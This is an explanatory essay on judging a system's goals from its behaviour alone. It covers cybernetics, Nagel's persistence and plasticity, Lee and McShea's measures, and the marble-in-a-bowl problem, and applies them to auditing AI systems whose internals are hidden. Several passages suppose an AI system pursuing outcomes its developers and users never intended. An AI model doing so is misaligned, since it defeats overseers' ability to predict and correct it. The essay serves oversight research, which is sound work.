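# Inferring a system's purpose from its behaviour without knowing its mechanism

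## What does it mean to judge a system's purpose without knowing its mechanism?

Judging a system's purpose from its behaviour means working out what the system is for by watching what it does, without seeing the parts inside. Biologists do this with animals, military analysts with enemy weapons, and researchers now with artificial intelligence (AI). Philosophers and engineers have argued about the practice since the 1940s, often using the homing torpedo as an example.

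Someone who knows nothing about torpedoes could watch several launches from a cliff and conclude that the torpedo's goal is to reach a ship. In one launch, a passing pod of whales draws the torpedo off course, and it turns back towards the ship once they have gone. In others, it starts from the south or the west of the ship and reaches it either way. Lee and McShea (2020) use this example in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* to introduce two marks of goal-directed behaviour: persistence (or recovery), which is returning to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity (or steering), which is reaching the same outcome from different starting points.

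The observer does not know the mechanism, meaning the parts inside the torpedo and how they produce its behaviour. The Allied navies were in much the same position in 1943, when Germany brought a real acoustic torpedo into service. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a US Navy report, describes how analysts worked out what was inside from intelligence and prisoners' accounts. They supposed that underwater microphones fed two electrical channels, one more sensitive to port and one to starboard, and that the rudder went hard over whenever one channel exceeded the other by about three decibels. Nothing in that arrangement distinguishes ships from other sources of noise. The torpedo steered towards propellers because they are noisy, so escort vessels began to tow a louder noisemaker about 200 yards astern.

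The observer's judgement was good enough to predict most runs, but it was wrong about what would happen near a noisemaker. Even the better judgement, that the torpedo seeks noise, was not enough for the navies to decide how many noisemakers a ship should tow. If the torpedo picked up sound from all directions, one noisemaker would hold it. If it could not detect sound from behind, it might pass over a single noisemaker and run on into the ship, so the safe choice was to tow two side by side. The British planned for two, while the Americans settled on one. The two kinds of torpedo could look much alike to an observer on a cliff with only a lone ship in view. The report concludes that no one could reliably evaluate a countermeasure without a detailed understanding of how the torpedo worked.

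### Four meanings of "what it is for"

The observer on the cliff predicts where the torpedo will end up. Someone who asks what a thing is for may want to know something else, since in ordinary speech that question can mean at least four different things.

A designer's intention for a system can differ from any goal found in its behaviour. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding paper of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), gives the example of a clock. The clock's maker had a purpose in mind, but its movement does not tend towards any final condition. The paper also mentions the roulette wheel, whose makers want its behaviour to have no aim. An observer could correctly find no goal in the wheel's behaviour and still not know that it was made for gambling.

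Hearts had no designer, yet people say what a heart is for. Tugby (2024) notes that philosophers of biology often base such claims on natural selection. Roughly, hearts exist today because the beating of earlier hearts helped the animals that had them. Training plays a similar role in AI. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts a system and keeps the adjustments that raise some score, so one can ask what the training favoured, regardless of what the engineers hoped for.

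Purpose can also mean the use someone makes of an object. Rosenblueth and colleagues observe that someone may use a gun for a definite purpose, but the same person can fire it at random, and nothing in the gun tends towards a target. An object's use can also change without any change in the object.

In the remaining sense, the one the cliff observer had in mind, a system's purpose is the outcome that the system itself pursues. Rosenblueth and colleagues call the target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because its own operation, and not just its owner's plans, is organised around reaching a target. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces the long-standing idea that artefacts get their purpose from outside while organisms appear to have purposes of their own. The torpedo doesn't fit this division, because it is an artefact with both kinds of purpose.

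A system's purpose can mean its goal or its function. Its goal is the outcome it tends to bring about or maintain across changing conditions. Its function is what it is for, as determined by a designer, a history of selection or a use. Behaviour is direct evidence only of the goal. An experimenter can move a ship and see whether a torpedo follows it, but this won't show what the torpedo's designer wanted. Learning that requires drawings, memos or asking the designer. Similarly, learning what selection favoured requires the history of the lineage, and learning what a device is used for requires watching its users more than the device.

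Behaviour can still give hints about function. A machine that reliably does something difficult probably had a maker who wanted it done. But even a fair account of what a system does can leave its purpose unknown, as happened with the acoustic torpedo. By May 1943 the British had information that the weapon steered by sound, with estimates of its speed, its turning circle and the range at which it would begin to home. The Allies learned only from prisoners of war that it was primarily for use against convoy escorts, so that U-boats could break up a convoy's defences. According to the Navy report, this possibility had not occurred to them.

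In an AI system, all four purposes can differ. A company may intend a helpful assistant, the training may have favoured answers that human raters liked, a customer may use the product to write software, and the system may tend towards an outcome that none of these people intended. Only the last is a fact about the system's own goal, and it usually worries an overseer most.

### Predicting without looking inside

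The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed an account of prediction that a lot of later work draws on, including work on AI. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asks how a person might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer and distinguishes three strategies, or stances.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but a computer has too many variables for it to work in practice. Someone taking the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that each part will do its job. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by glancing at its exterior, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. This method works only while the clock is in working order. If the clock were pumped full of liquid helium, predicting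 its behaviour would require the physical stance.

Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, which left the intentional stance. The predictor treats the machine as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. In chess, this means looking for the best move and expecting the computer to play it.

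An observer who doesn't know a system's mechanism can still predict its behaviour by assuming that it is rational. If a system is good at reaching some outcome, the best available route to that outcome is a decent guess at what it will do, whether it runs on neurons, transistors or clockwork. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather causes food to run short. This description requires no knowledge of the bear's brain, and it helps an observer anticipate what bears might do as the climate changes. It could also mislead. If shortening days, and not cold, set off hibernation in some population, every past winter would fit both descriptions, but the forecast for a warm winter would be wrong. A similar mathematical result in the paper shows that even if we assume an AI system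 is competent and acts optimally, its past behaviour only partly determines what it will do in a new environment.

Attributing a goal to a system is useful when it predicts something the observer could not already have predicted without it. Dennett considers the objection that his intentional stance can be applied too easily. If we credit the lectern in his lecture room with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to remain there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. He replies that the attribution adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

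Researchers disagree about whether a success of this kind reveals a fact about the system. Dennett holds that an observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but that its success or failure is perfectly objective. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, because any score reflects only the fit between a formal model and the system. The two positions are closer than they sound, because how well a model fits is also a fact. Rajcic and Søgaard's case is harder to answer when they point out that the observer chooses the model, and therefore which goals can be detected. For example, a measurement can't show whether a tennis player is trying to win, to win by a margin, or to win within the hour unless the observer has thought to distinguish these goals.

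Dennett's method also takes a purpose as given and predicts behaviour from it, whereas an overseer of an AI system has the behaviour and wants to infer the purpose. For chess the rules supply the purpose, and for animals Dennett relies on the need to survive and on a general faith that natural selection has produced good designs. An overseer has no such basis for assuming a purpose, and often wants to infer it because nobody is sure that the system ended up with the intended one. Dennett called predictions from the intentional stance "very precarious" even when there is such a basis, since they assume rationality and fail wherever a weakness in the design makes that assumption false.

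### Why overseers of AI want the inference anyway

The intentional stance is appealing for large language models because the alternatives are poor. Rajcic and Søgaard describe such a model as a mathematical function with some extra features and typically billions of numerical weights, which are "unfathomable to the engineer". The chess programs that Dennett thought too complex to predict from their design at least had programmers, who could look up what a given routine was supposed to do. A neural network's weights are set by a training procedure, which leaves no record of what each one is for. The physical stance is available in a sense, since anyone who has the weights can run the network and get its output for a given input. But each run covers only one input, so it reveals about as much as testing the system from outside.

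Many people who judge AI systems do not have access to the weights. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort an auditor's access into levels. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Gray-box access adds partial views of the system's operation, such as some of the activations (the intermediate values a network computes) or the reasoning a model writes while working towards an answer. White-box access covers the full activations, the weights and the architecture. A separate category, outside-the-box access, covers training data, source code, documentation and the organisation's records.

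In the strict sense, black-box evidence comes only from a system's inputs and outputs, while white-box evidence comes from inside it, such as from its code, weights or activations. Authors draw the boundary in different places. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that black-box access may sometimes include written reasoning. This matters because reasoning that names a goal is a different sort of evidence from a pattern of actions that fits one.

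An auditor's access also determines which of the four questions they can investigate. Design documents are evidence of what the developer intended, training data and scoring rules of what the training favoured, and usage logs of what people do with the product. An auditor with only black-box access has direct evidence about the system's goal but has to guess at the answers to the other three questions.

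Outside researchers commonly have to judge an AI system without knowing its mechanism. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that they often rely on black-box interaction, while a company's own teams may see everything. It also reports that competition is making companies more secretive, with partial exceptions such as Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, model internals or written reasoning. The deeper access that existed came through a few pilots with the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research and through testing by American and British government institutes. Evaluators seldom had more than a few weeks, and often had only days.

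That paper gives too little attention to one of its practical complaints, that overloaded providers sometimes swap in a weaker or compressed model without telling the evaluator. This can mislead someone trying to infer a goal, because Lee and McShea's measures of persistence and plasticity depend on the system keeping the same organisation from one trial to the next. An auditor who has unknowingly tested two systems may average the results and infer a goal that neither system has.

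Demand for outside judgement is nevertheless growing. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in December 2026 to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Company insiders face the same problem, because they can inspect a system's internals but find mostly numbers there.

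A reliable way to infer a system's goal from its behaviour would be useful because no test suite can cover every situation that a widely used system will meet, whereas a correctly identified goal could help predict behaviour in situations nobody has tried. In *Introducing Project Telos*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues argue that fully solving the alignment problem, which means keeping AI systems from pursuing goals at odds with their users' intent, requires being able to say with confidence which goals a system is pursuing and how strongly. They add that no robust method for doing so exists yet. In their early experiments, they put an AI agent in a simple grid, then add walls, move the target square or shift the agent partway through its route, and watch whether it still reaches the target.

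We therefore need to know when recovery and steering reliably distinguish the outcome a system pursues from a similar one, such as finding noise rather than ships. We also need to know how much, if anything, an overseer can infer from that outcome about what the designer intended, what the training favoured or what users will do with the system.

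## Which patterns of behaviour are taken as signs of a goal?

The best-known attempt to define purpose by behaviour came out of weapons research. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that during the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. It would use tracking data to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. In 1943, they and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth proposed a single method for studying machines and animals.

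Rosenblueth and colleagues classify an object's behaviour by its output, which is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and by how that output depends on outside events. They deliberately ignore the object's internal structure. They call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if it doesn't, as with a thrown stone or a soaring bird. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches some definite relation in space or time to another object or event. Otherwise it is random.

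"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal. The paper admits that this definition is vague, but holds that people know purpose from their own actions. Someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to their mouth, not to contract certain muscles in a certain order.

### Steering by feedback

Purposeful behaviour divides further by whether signals from the goal correct it along the way. An acoustic torpedo gets such signals throughout its run, but a frog striking at a fly gets none because the strike is over too quickly. Corrected behaviour may also involve prediction. An amoeba follows whatever source it is reacting to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be.

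Rosenblueth and colleagues are referring to correction by negative feedback, in which the gap between a system's state and its goal drives changes that shrink the gap. *The Engineering of Purpose* gives the example of a toilet cistern, where a float falls with the water and opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve shuts. Positive feedback instead enlarges a change, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

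Negative feedback can also go wrong. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagine a machine chasing a moving light. If it overshoots badly, it receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further the other way, and eventually misses the light. They compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their lips. An observer who looked only at whether the machine and the patient reached their targets would conclude that neither had a goal.

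Commentators disagree about whether this account leaves the mechanism out. Lee and McShea class it as mechanistic because it explains goal-directed behaviour by feedback inside the system, while Tugby, in *Teleology*, treats it as largely behaviourist. An observer can often detect feedback from outside by moving the target halfway through a run and watching whether the object changes course. But the 1943 essay relies on the frog's internal workings when it argues that nerve impulses would hardly have time to travel from the retina to the brain and on to the muscles.

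### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the essay seven years later. *Philosophy of Science* printed his criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and his rejoinder together in its October 1950 issue. In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complain that Taylor objected emphatically to almost everything in their essay, including its definition of behaviour and its statement that a system may reach a final condition.

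The objection about final conditions is the most serious for anyone trying to infer a goal. Every process ends in some state, so if a goal is merely the state a process reaches, any outcome counts as a goal. Taylor used the example of a pendulum that swings back to its lowest point after a gust of wind. He suspected that people single out a machine's goal only by tacitly relying on human purposes, such as what its owner wants from it.

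Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with the example of a car that follows a man down a road, apparently to run him over. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls, rather than a driver, steered it. They also denied that a machine's goal is simply its maker's goal. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports their point that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people even if its designer did not intend this. An observer could discover this by putting the weapon in different situations and seeing what it pursued.

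Taylor conceded in the rejoinder that this removed some of the difficulties, and offered a different account in which purposeful behaviour requires a desire and a belief. Either may be unconscious, in the sense that a man whose chair collapses had believed, without thinking about it, that it would hold him. Taylor added that people do not need to watch their own behaviour to know what they are trying to do.

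The reply answers Taylor's worry about borrowed purposes fairly well, since a machine that hunts the wrong people isn't following its designer's wishes. It is a weaker answer to the pendulum example, because a pendulum also returns to the same place from many different situations. And if Taylor was right that purposes consist of beliefs and desires, behaviour could still be evidence of a purpose without being what makes something have one.

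### Persistence and plasticity

Other writers of the period tried to say more exactly what an observer should look for. The biologist E. S. Russell wrote in 1945 of "the use of alternative means towards the same end". Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), wanted an account that would cover people, organisms without intentions and machines, and required that a system adjust its behaviour to its target. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), proposed plasticity as the distinguishing mark, and his version covers different environments as well as different starting positions. The philosopher Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to the subject in lectures published in *Teleology Revisited* (1979).

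The torpedo showed both plasticity and persistence, which Tugby defines more exactly. Plasticity covers reaching an outcome by different causal routes as well as from different starting positions. Persistence requires the system to compensate for disturbances, but only those within a certain range. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome without compensation.

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes Nagel's own example, the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent. If one person drinks two litres of water, their kidneys pass a lot of dilute urine. If another spends the morning digging in the sun, their kidneys retain water and thirst makes them drink. The process is plastic because both people end up near 90 per cent, despite starting on opposite sides of it and taking different routes.

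The digger's body shows persistence on a hot afternoon. As sweating keeps removing water, the kidneys keep cutting back what they release. The sweating counts as a disturbance because the blood would have become too concentrated if nothing else had changed. That did not happen, so an observer can't establish it from a healthy digger's steady 90 per cent, which might suggest that the heat had no effect on the body's water at all. The observer needs a comparison, such as a patient whose kidneys do not respond.

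Nagel's formal definition, which Tugby sets out, describes a system by the states of its relevant parts. Here these might be how much water the kidneys release, the skin loses and the gut takes in. A primary variation is a change in one of these that would take the system out of its goal state if the others stayed the same. The system is directively organised if the other parts then change in ways that keep it in the goal state or bring it back towards that state. Nagel also allows for variations in the environment, such as a hotter day.

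Directive organisation comes in degrees, because one system may cope with a wider range of primary variations than another. The human body, for example, can make up for the water lost in an afternoon of sweating but not for a week without water. A system tested only within the range it can handle could therefore seem more capable than it is, and one tested far outside that range could seem to have no goal.

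### What the definitions assume about the inside

Braithwaite comes closest to ignoring a system's internal organisation. Nagel's definition requires the system's parts to respond to one another's changes, but it does not specify what the parts are or how they respond. An observer can collect good evidence of plasticity and persistence without knowing either.

But Nagel adds a requirement, taken from Sommerhoff, that Okasha calls "somewhat obscure". The states of the parts must be independent, or orthogonal, meaning roughly that no law of nature ties them together. For example, no law of physics makes the kidneys release less water when the skin loses more, so the body has to make that connection. Nagel wanted this requirement to rule out cases like a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl. An observer can't check whether a system meets the requirement without knowing something about its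 parts. Lee and McShea list Sommerhoff as a behavioural theorist, but Tugby groups him with Nagel as someone who added constraints of this kind.

Nagel still thought the definition should be based on behaviour. The biologist Ernst Mayr disagreed, holding that a process is goal-directed when an internal program guides it. Nagel objected that we cannot see such programs, yet we judge reliably which processes have goals, so our judgements must rest on something else. He also thought a program was not enough to make a process goal-directed. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, recalls the example of the knee-jerk reflex, which a program may control but which shows no persistence.

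Okasha is not convinced by the argument about unseen programs, because it confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. Mayr could accept that people usually judge this by watching behaviour and still be right that a goal consists in something internal. Okasha's objection seems correct, and it matters to an overseer because, if Mayr was right, behavioural signs may be good evidence of a goal and still occasionally point to one that isn't there.

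In a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel observed that scientists before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because they thought each sought its natural place. People later reclassified such systems because they had learned more about the physical causes, though stones fell the same way throughout. Nagel concluded that it was at least an open question whether the distinction between systems with and without goals always has an objective basis.

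Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, argue that philosophers have overlooked the source of guidance, which is a larger structure that contains the system. On their theory, this structure produces the system's persistence and plasticity, as when the Earth's magnetic field guides a sea turtle to its home beach. Internal mechanisms are necessary, but the direction always comes from outside the system. They cite experiments on dung beetles, which roll their balls of dung in a straight line away from the pile so that other beetles can't steal them. Beetles that could see the Milky Way kept a straight course, but those that researchers fitted with shields to hide the night sky became disoriented.

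An outside observer can use the theory without accepting all of it. It may be hard to find out what guides a beetle by examining its brain, but an experimenter can cover the sky and see whether the beetle's behaviour changes.

### Putting numbers on persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea turned both properties into measurements. They define persistence as a bias towards the goal, beyond what chance would produce. The observer divides an entity's path into moves and counts how many bring it closer to the goal. If G is the number of such moves, N is the total and R is the proportion that a randomly moving entity would make by chance, then persistence is

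P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R).

An entity moving freely along a line has R = 0.5. If 60 of its 100 moves are towards the goal, P is 0.2. P is about 0 for a random walker and 1 for an entity that always moves towards the goal.

R, the probability of moving towards the goal by chance, depends on the surroundings. A bacterium at the edge of a dish will tend to move towards the middle even if the middle isn't its goal, because it can't move outwards. Where every possible move leads towards the goal, as in some corners, R is 1 and persistence is undefined.

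Lee and McShea measure plasticity by how much longer an entity's path to the goal becomes as its starting point moves further away. They don't just check whether it reaches the goal, because in one or two dimensions even a random walker gets there eventually unless something stops it. They plot median path length against starting distance, fit a line with slope S, and define plasticity as Q = 1/S. A perfectly directed entity takes a straight line, so each extra centimetre of starting distance adds one centimetre of path, and Q is 1. Q falls as paths become more roundabout.

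A system can score high on one measure and low on the other. Lee and McShea imagine someone who nearly always moves closer to a goal, but in fine zigzags, which gives high persistence and low plasticity. Another person drifts about most of the time and occasionally dashes straight for the goal, which gives low persistence and high plasticity.

Lee and McShea's first trial used recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel where a chemical attractant grew steadily more concentrated towards one end. These bacteria swim straight, then tumble and set off in a random direction. They swim straight for longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position along the channel every half second, which gave about 265,000 moves in total. In most of the channel, about 52 per cent of the moves were towards the higher concentration, which is a persistence of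 around 0.04.

This bias is clear in such a large sample, but too small to detect by watching one bacterium. Over 100 independent moves, a random swimmer would often score 0.1 or −0.1 by chance. *E. coli* cannot metabolise the attractant used, so the bacteria were heading towards higher concentrations of a chemical that would not feed them.

To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea had to decide where the goal was. They drew an arbitrary line across the channel and used only the paths that reached it, which gave a slope of 1.401 and a plasticity of 0.714. A line nearer the concentrated end gave a slope of 1.994 and a plasticity of 0.502. They take the difference as a sign that plasticity varies with the concentration. It also means that the same recordings give different scores depending on where the researchers put the goal, and the bacteria had no reason to stop at either line.

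In the other trial, a person used one finger to search a metal plate for a heat source hidden beneath it. The finger started at the centre and moved along the lines of a grid of 17 by 9 points, about 2.5 centimetres apart. Over 40 runs, persistence mostly lay between 0.08 and 0.47 at distances of up to about 12 grid units. The person first felt the heat 3.9 units away on average. Persistence was much higher within that distance than beyond it, but plasticity was only 0.176.

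| | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in a chemical gradient | about 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.714 or 0.502, depending on the goal line |
| Person searching for heat | 0.08 to 0.47 at up to about 12 grid units | 0.176 |

Lee and McShea warn against concluding that bacteria are more plastic than people, because the set-ups were so different. The grid lowered the person's score because the starting distance was measured in a straight line, while the path had to follow the grid. Even a perfect route to a source lying diagonally would have scored about 0.71.

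The person's results are more useful for another reason. The experimenters had asked the person to find the heat source, so nobody had to guess the goal, and the person was presumably pursuing it from the first move. Yet persistence was only 0.09 when the source was eight to nine units away, and even that may have come from avoiding the edges of the plate to cover new ground. The score seems to have depended more on how much the person could sense than on how much they wanted to find the heat. An overseer who saw an equally low score in an unfamiliar system could not tell whether it lacked the goal or only the information needed to pursue it.

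Lee and McShea state two limits on using this method to discover an unknown goal. The first is that the observer must already know where the goal is, because otherwise they can't tell which moves are towards it. An observer can try several candidates and compare their scores, but the formulas can't generate a candidate that nobody has thought of. For the torpedo in its simplest runs, with one noisy ship and nothing else in the water, "reach the ship" and "reach the noise" would get identical scores.

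No score marks the point at which a system begins to count as goal-directed. Lee and McShea designed their measures of persistence and plasticity for systems that people already agree have goals, and they leave open whether anyone will ever find a threshold. A high score cannot replace that agreement, because bullets fired straight at a target from various distances would score a perfect 1 on both measures, although a bullet does not correct its course. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl would also score well.

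## Why does a marble in a bowl pass the same tests?

A marble in a bowl rolls back when someone pushes it up the side, and it reaches the bottom from any point on the rim, so it shows persistence and plasticity. Yet few people would say that a marble or Taylor's pendulum has a goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem, because these systems settle into one state, an equilibrium, under ordinary physical forces.

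One could accept that marbles have goals. Nagel thought this would make the concept superfluous, since it would apply to nearly every process. Bedau adds that a broken system would count as pursuing the wrong goal, so a faulty thermostat that holds a room at 35 degrees would have 35 degrees as its goal. That seems less absurd if we separate goals from functions, because the thermostat can pursue 35 degrees while its function is still to keep people comfortable.

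Bedau also rejects the idea that a goal is any end state that interests people. Undiscovered organisms presumably have goals that interest nobody, and caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal.

### Bedau's pendulums

Perhaps marbles and pendulums are too simple. Nagel tried to capture this by requiring independent variables, but left it unclear which variables had to be independent. Bedau works through the possible readings in terms of deflecting forces, which push a system away from its supposed goal, and restoring forces, which bring it back.

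On the simplest reading, at least two independent variables must govern the system. This excludes an ideal pendulum, which depends only on gravity. But a pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature has two independent variables, because the temperature can't be calculated from the strength of gravity. A pendulum hanging from a drifting balloon also has two, because air pressure sets its altitude and therefore, very slightly, the pull of gravity. Neither pendulum has a goal, yet both pass the test, as would most real pendulums, since things like air resistance affect them.

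Only gravity brings those bobs back, so a stricter condition, requiring two independent restoring forces, would exclude them. The body's control of water in the blood meets this condition, because the kidneys remove water and, in Nagel's simplified account, the muscles release it. Bedau's counterexample is a steel bob swinging above a magnet. It also meets the condition, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob to the bottom, but adding a magnet does not give a pendulum a goal.

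Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and magnetism act independently. But it would also exclude the control of water in the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the concentration of water and not to each other.

Another reading requires the deflecting forces to be independent of the restoring forces. A pendulum fails this condition because pushing the bob further out increases the pull back. But a healthy body fails it too, since the more water it loses, the more it conserves. In any system that compensates reliably for disturbances, the restoring forces depend on the deflecting ones, so the condition excludes most of the systems that Nagel wanted to count as goal-directed.

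Nagel's last version makes an exception for dependence that the system itself creates. His example is the Watt governor, a spinning device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, its arms can spread to any width at any engine speed, because no law of nature links the two. Bedau replies that the marble's recovery also depends on how the system is put together, not just on the law of gravity, because nothing would return the marble to the bottom if the bowl were shattered.

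A last proposal rules out systems in which the causal path from disturbance to correction is simple and direct. Bedau imagines a complicated device that still has no goal. A steel bob hangs from a rubber band above an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature and so the length of the band.

This counterexample is weaker than the others. The traffic changes the pendulum's length but does not respond to the bob's position, and the magnet still pulls a displaced bob back directly. In a body, something detects the change in the blood and sets off a separate process that corrects it. A condition requiring that arrangement would exclude the Golden Gate pendulum but, like Nagel's original requirement, would be hard to check from outside. Bedau also thinks that definitions based on feedback have similar problems.

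### Does a goal have to be good for something?

Bedau concludes that marbles and pendulums have no goals because their settling is of no value to anything, not because they are too simple. Suppose an animal's organ of balance were a marble-like object in a bowl-like hollow, or a person checked whether a table was steady by putting a bowl with a marble in it on top. The marble would move exactly as before, but its movement would now benefit the animal or person, and Bedau holds that this would make it part of a goal-directed system.

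Bedau argues that being part of something more complex is not enough to give the marble a goal, since a solar system is complex and may contain simple equilibrium systems without having any goals. The beneficiary must also have interests of its own. Water is good for a plant because the plant can be better or worse off. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a continual flow of water, but the water isn't good for the whirlpool because it has no interests.

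The value account explains why people hesitate over marbles, but the two examples seem to be about function. The marble in the animal's head has a function, which is to help the animal balance. It's less clear that the marble now pursues anything, since it's the animal that seeks balance.

Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply to Taylor describes a harder case, a weapon that hunts innocent people against its designer's wishes. The hunting may benefit nobody. Bedau allows in a note that a system need not actually be of value if an appropriate person believed or intended it to be. The designer intended a benefit, but from different behaviour, so it is unclear whether this exception covers the weapon. Anyone worried that an AI system might pursue an outcome nobody wanted needs a definition that clearly includes such cases.

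### Accepting the marble, or charging it for energy

Babcock and McShea accept that the marble has a goal, though only minimally. In their theory, a larger structure around a system, which they call a field, guides it. Gravity guides a ball in a bowl much as the night sky guides a dung beetle. Even the sloping bank of a lake counts as a field, because it directs rain into the water. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, also count hurricanes as goal-directed systems, which form an eye and an eye wall and restore themselves after disturbances.

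The theory does exclude some things. A slow mechanical watch is not goal-directed because it stays slow until someone resets it, whereas a watch that takes the time from a phone corrects itself. The theory also excludes a thrown ball, because it does not return to its old path after the wind deflects it.

McShea and Babcock grade systems by the number of nested levels of structure, to avoid treating a ball and a beetle alike. The ball is a solid object in a gravitational field, with no relevant internal structure. A bacterium following food has some internal structure that helps direct it. A beetle has many more levels, along with parallel systems for avoiding obstacles, finding mates and regulating its body.

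This answers Nagel's worry that the concept would no longer distinguish anything, but an observer can't count levels of nesting from outside. Scores based on behaviour can even reverse the ranking. A marble that creeps to the bottom of a bowl of thick oil without overshooting would have a persistence of 1, far above that of Lee and McShea's *E. coli*.

Another reply depends on whether a system needs energy to stay where it is. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system moves towards from anywhere in a surrounding region. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor, but a marble can rest there without using any energy. A human body at 37 degrees in a cold room is far from equilibrium, because it would cool down if it stopped burning fuel.

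An outsider can sometimes test for this by cutting off the energy supply and seeing whether the state collapses. But hurricanes and bathtub whirlpools would also pass, since they last only while something drives them.

Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, object that the energy condition also excludes too much. They studied Lenia, a simulated world in which each cell of a grid repeatedly updates its value according to the values around it. Some patterns in Lenia, called creatures, hold their shape as they travel. The team put four creatures in ten environments containing regions that supplied no information, and started each creature in 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from these regions or skirt their edges, while the fourth usually died. Lenia has no obvious equivalent of energy, so none of the creatures would have a goal under Heylighen's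 condition. The team instead suggests a single scale that includes the ball in the bowl.

If the three survivors have a goal, it is probably to keep their shape, and avoiding blind regions is a side effect, although anyone watching them would probably say that avoidance was the goal. The team later blotted out small patches at every point on each creature's body. Large turns happened only during slow recoveries that badly distorted the shape, and the spots that caused them lay next to spots where damage was fatal or beyond recovery. Lenia's rules restore a creature's shape but not its heading, so a creature can recover facing a different way. Cool and colleagues note that these turns could just as well have led towards the blind regions.

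*A Matter of Time* (2026) defines goal-directedness more strictly, as the tendency of a self-maintaining system to preserve or restore the conditions it needs to survive. This definition excludes the marble, but it also excludes the acoustic torpedo, whose designers assigned its target. Most AI systems would fail it too, however persistently they pursued an outcome.

### Body weight and Daisyworld

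Scientists face the same problem when they study body weight. Many adults stay near one weight for years, and people who diet often regain what they lost. According to set-point theory, the brain compares the body's fat stores with a reference level and adjusts appetite and energy use to keep them near it. According to settling-point theory, weight comes to rest where the energy people eat matches the energy they burn, without any reference level.

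A little arithmetic shows why recovery cannot decide between the theories. Suppose someone eats E kilocalories a day and burns k kilocalories per kilogram of body weight. Their weight will stop changing at

W = E / k.

If E is 2,400 and k is 30, the stable weight is 80 kilograms. If an illness brings the person down to 70 kilograms, they burn only 2,100 kilocalories a day, and the daily surplus of 300 moves them back toward 80. Someone who starts at 90 will drift down to 80. The model shows both persistence and plasticity, although nothing in it represents 80 kilograms or compares anything with it.

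The settling-point theory easily explains why populations get heavier when food becomes richer. With E at 2,700, the same person settles at 90 kilograms. Set-point theorists have to explain why the reference level moved or the defence failed. But the simple settling model also wrongly predicts that people who lose weight will burn less energy only in proportion to their smaller size, and that their appetite will not change. In 1995, Rudolph Leibel, Michael Rosenbaum and Jules Hirsch reported that people held 10 per cent below their usual weight burned less energy than expected for their new size.

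In 2016, David Polidori, Kevin Hall and colleagues studied a diabetes drug that makes patients lose sugar in their urine, so they lose calories without noticing. The researchers estimated that patients ate about 100 more kilocalories a day for each kilogram they had lost. Appetite therefore opposes weight loss, as the set-point theory predicts. But this doesn't show that the body defends one particular weight. Some researchers propose that the body resists change only when weight passes an upper or lower limit, and that weight drifts freely in between.

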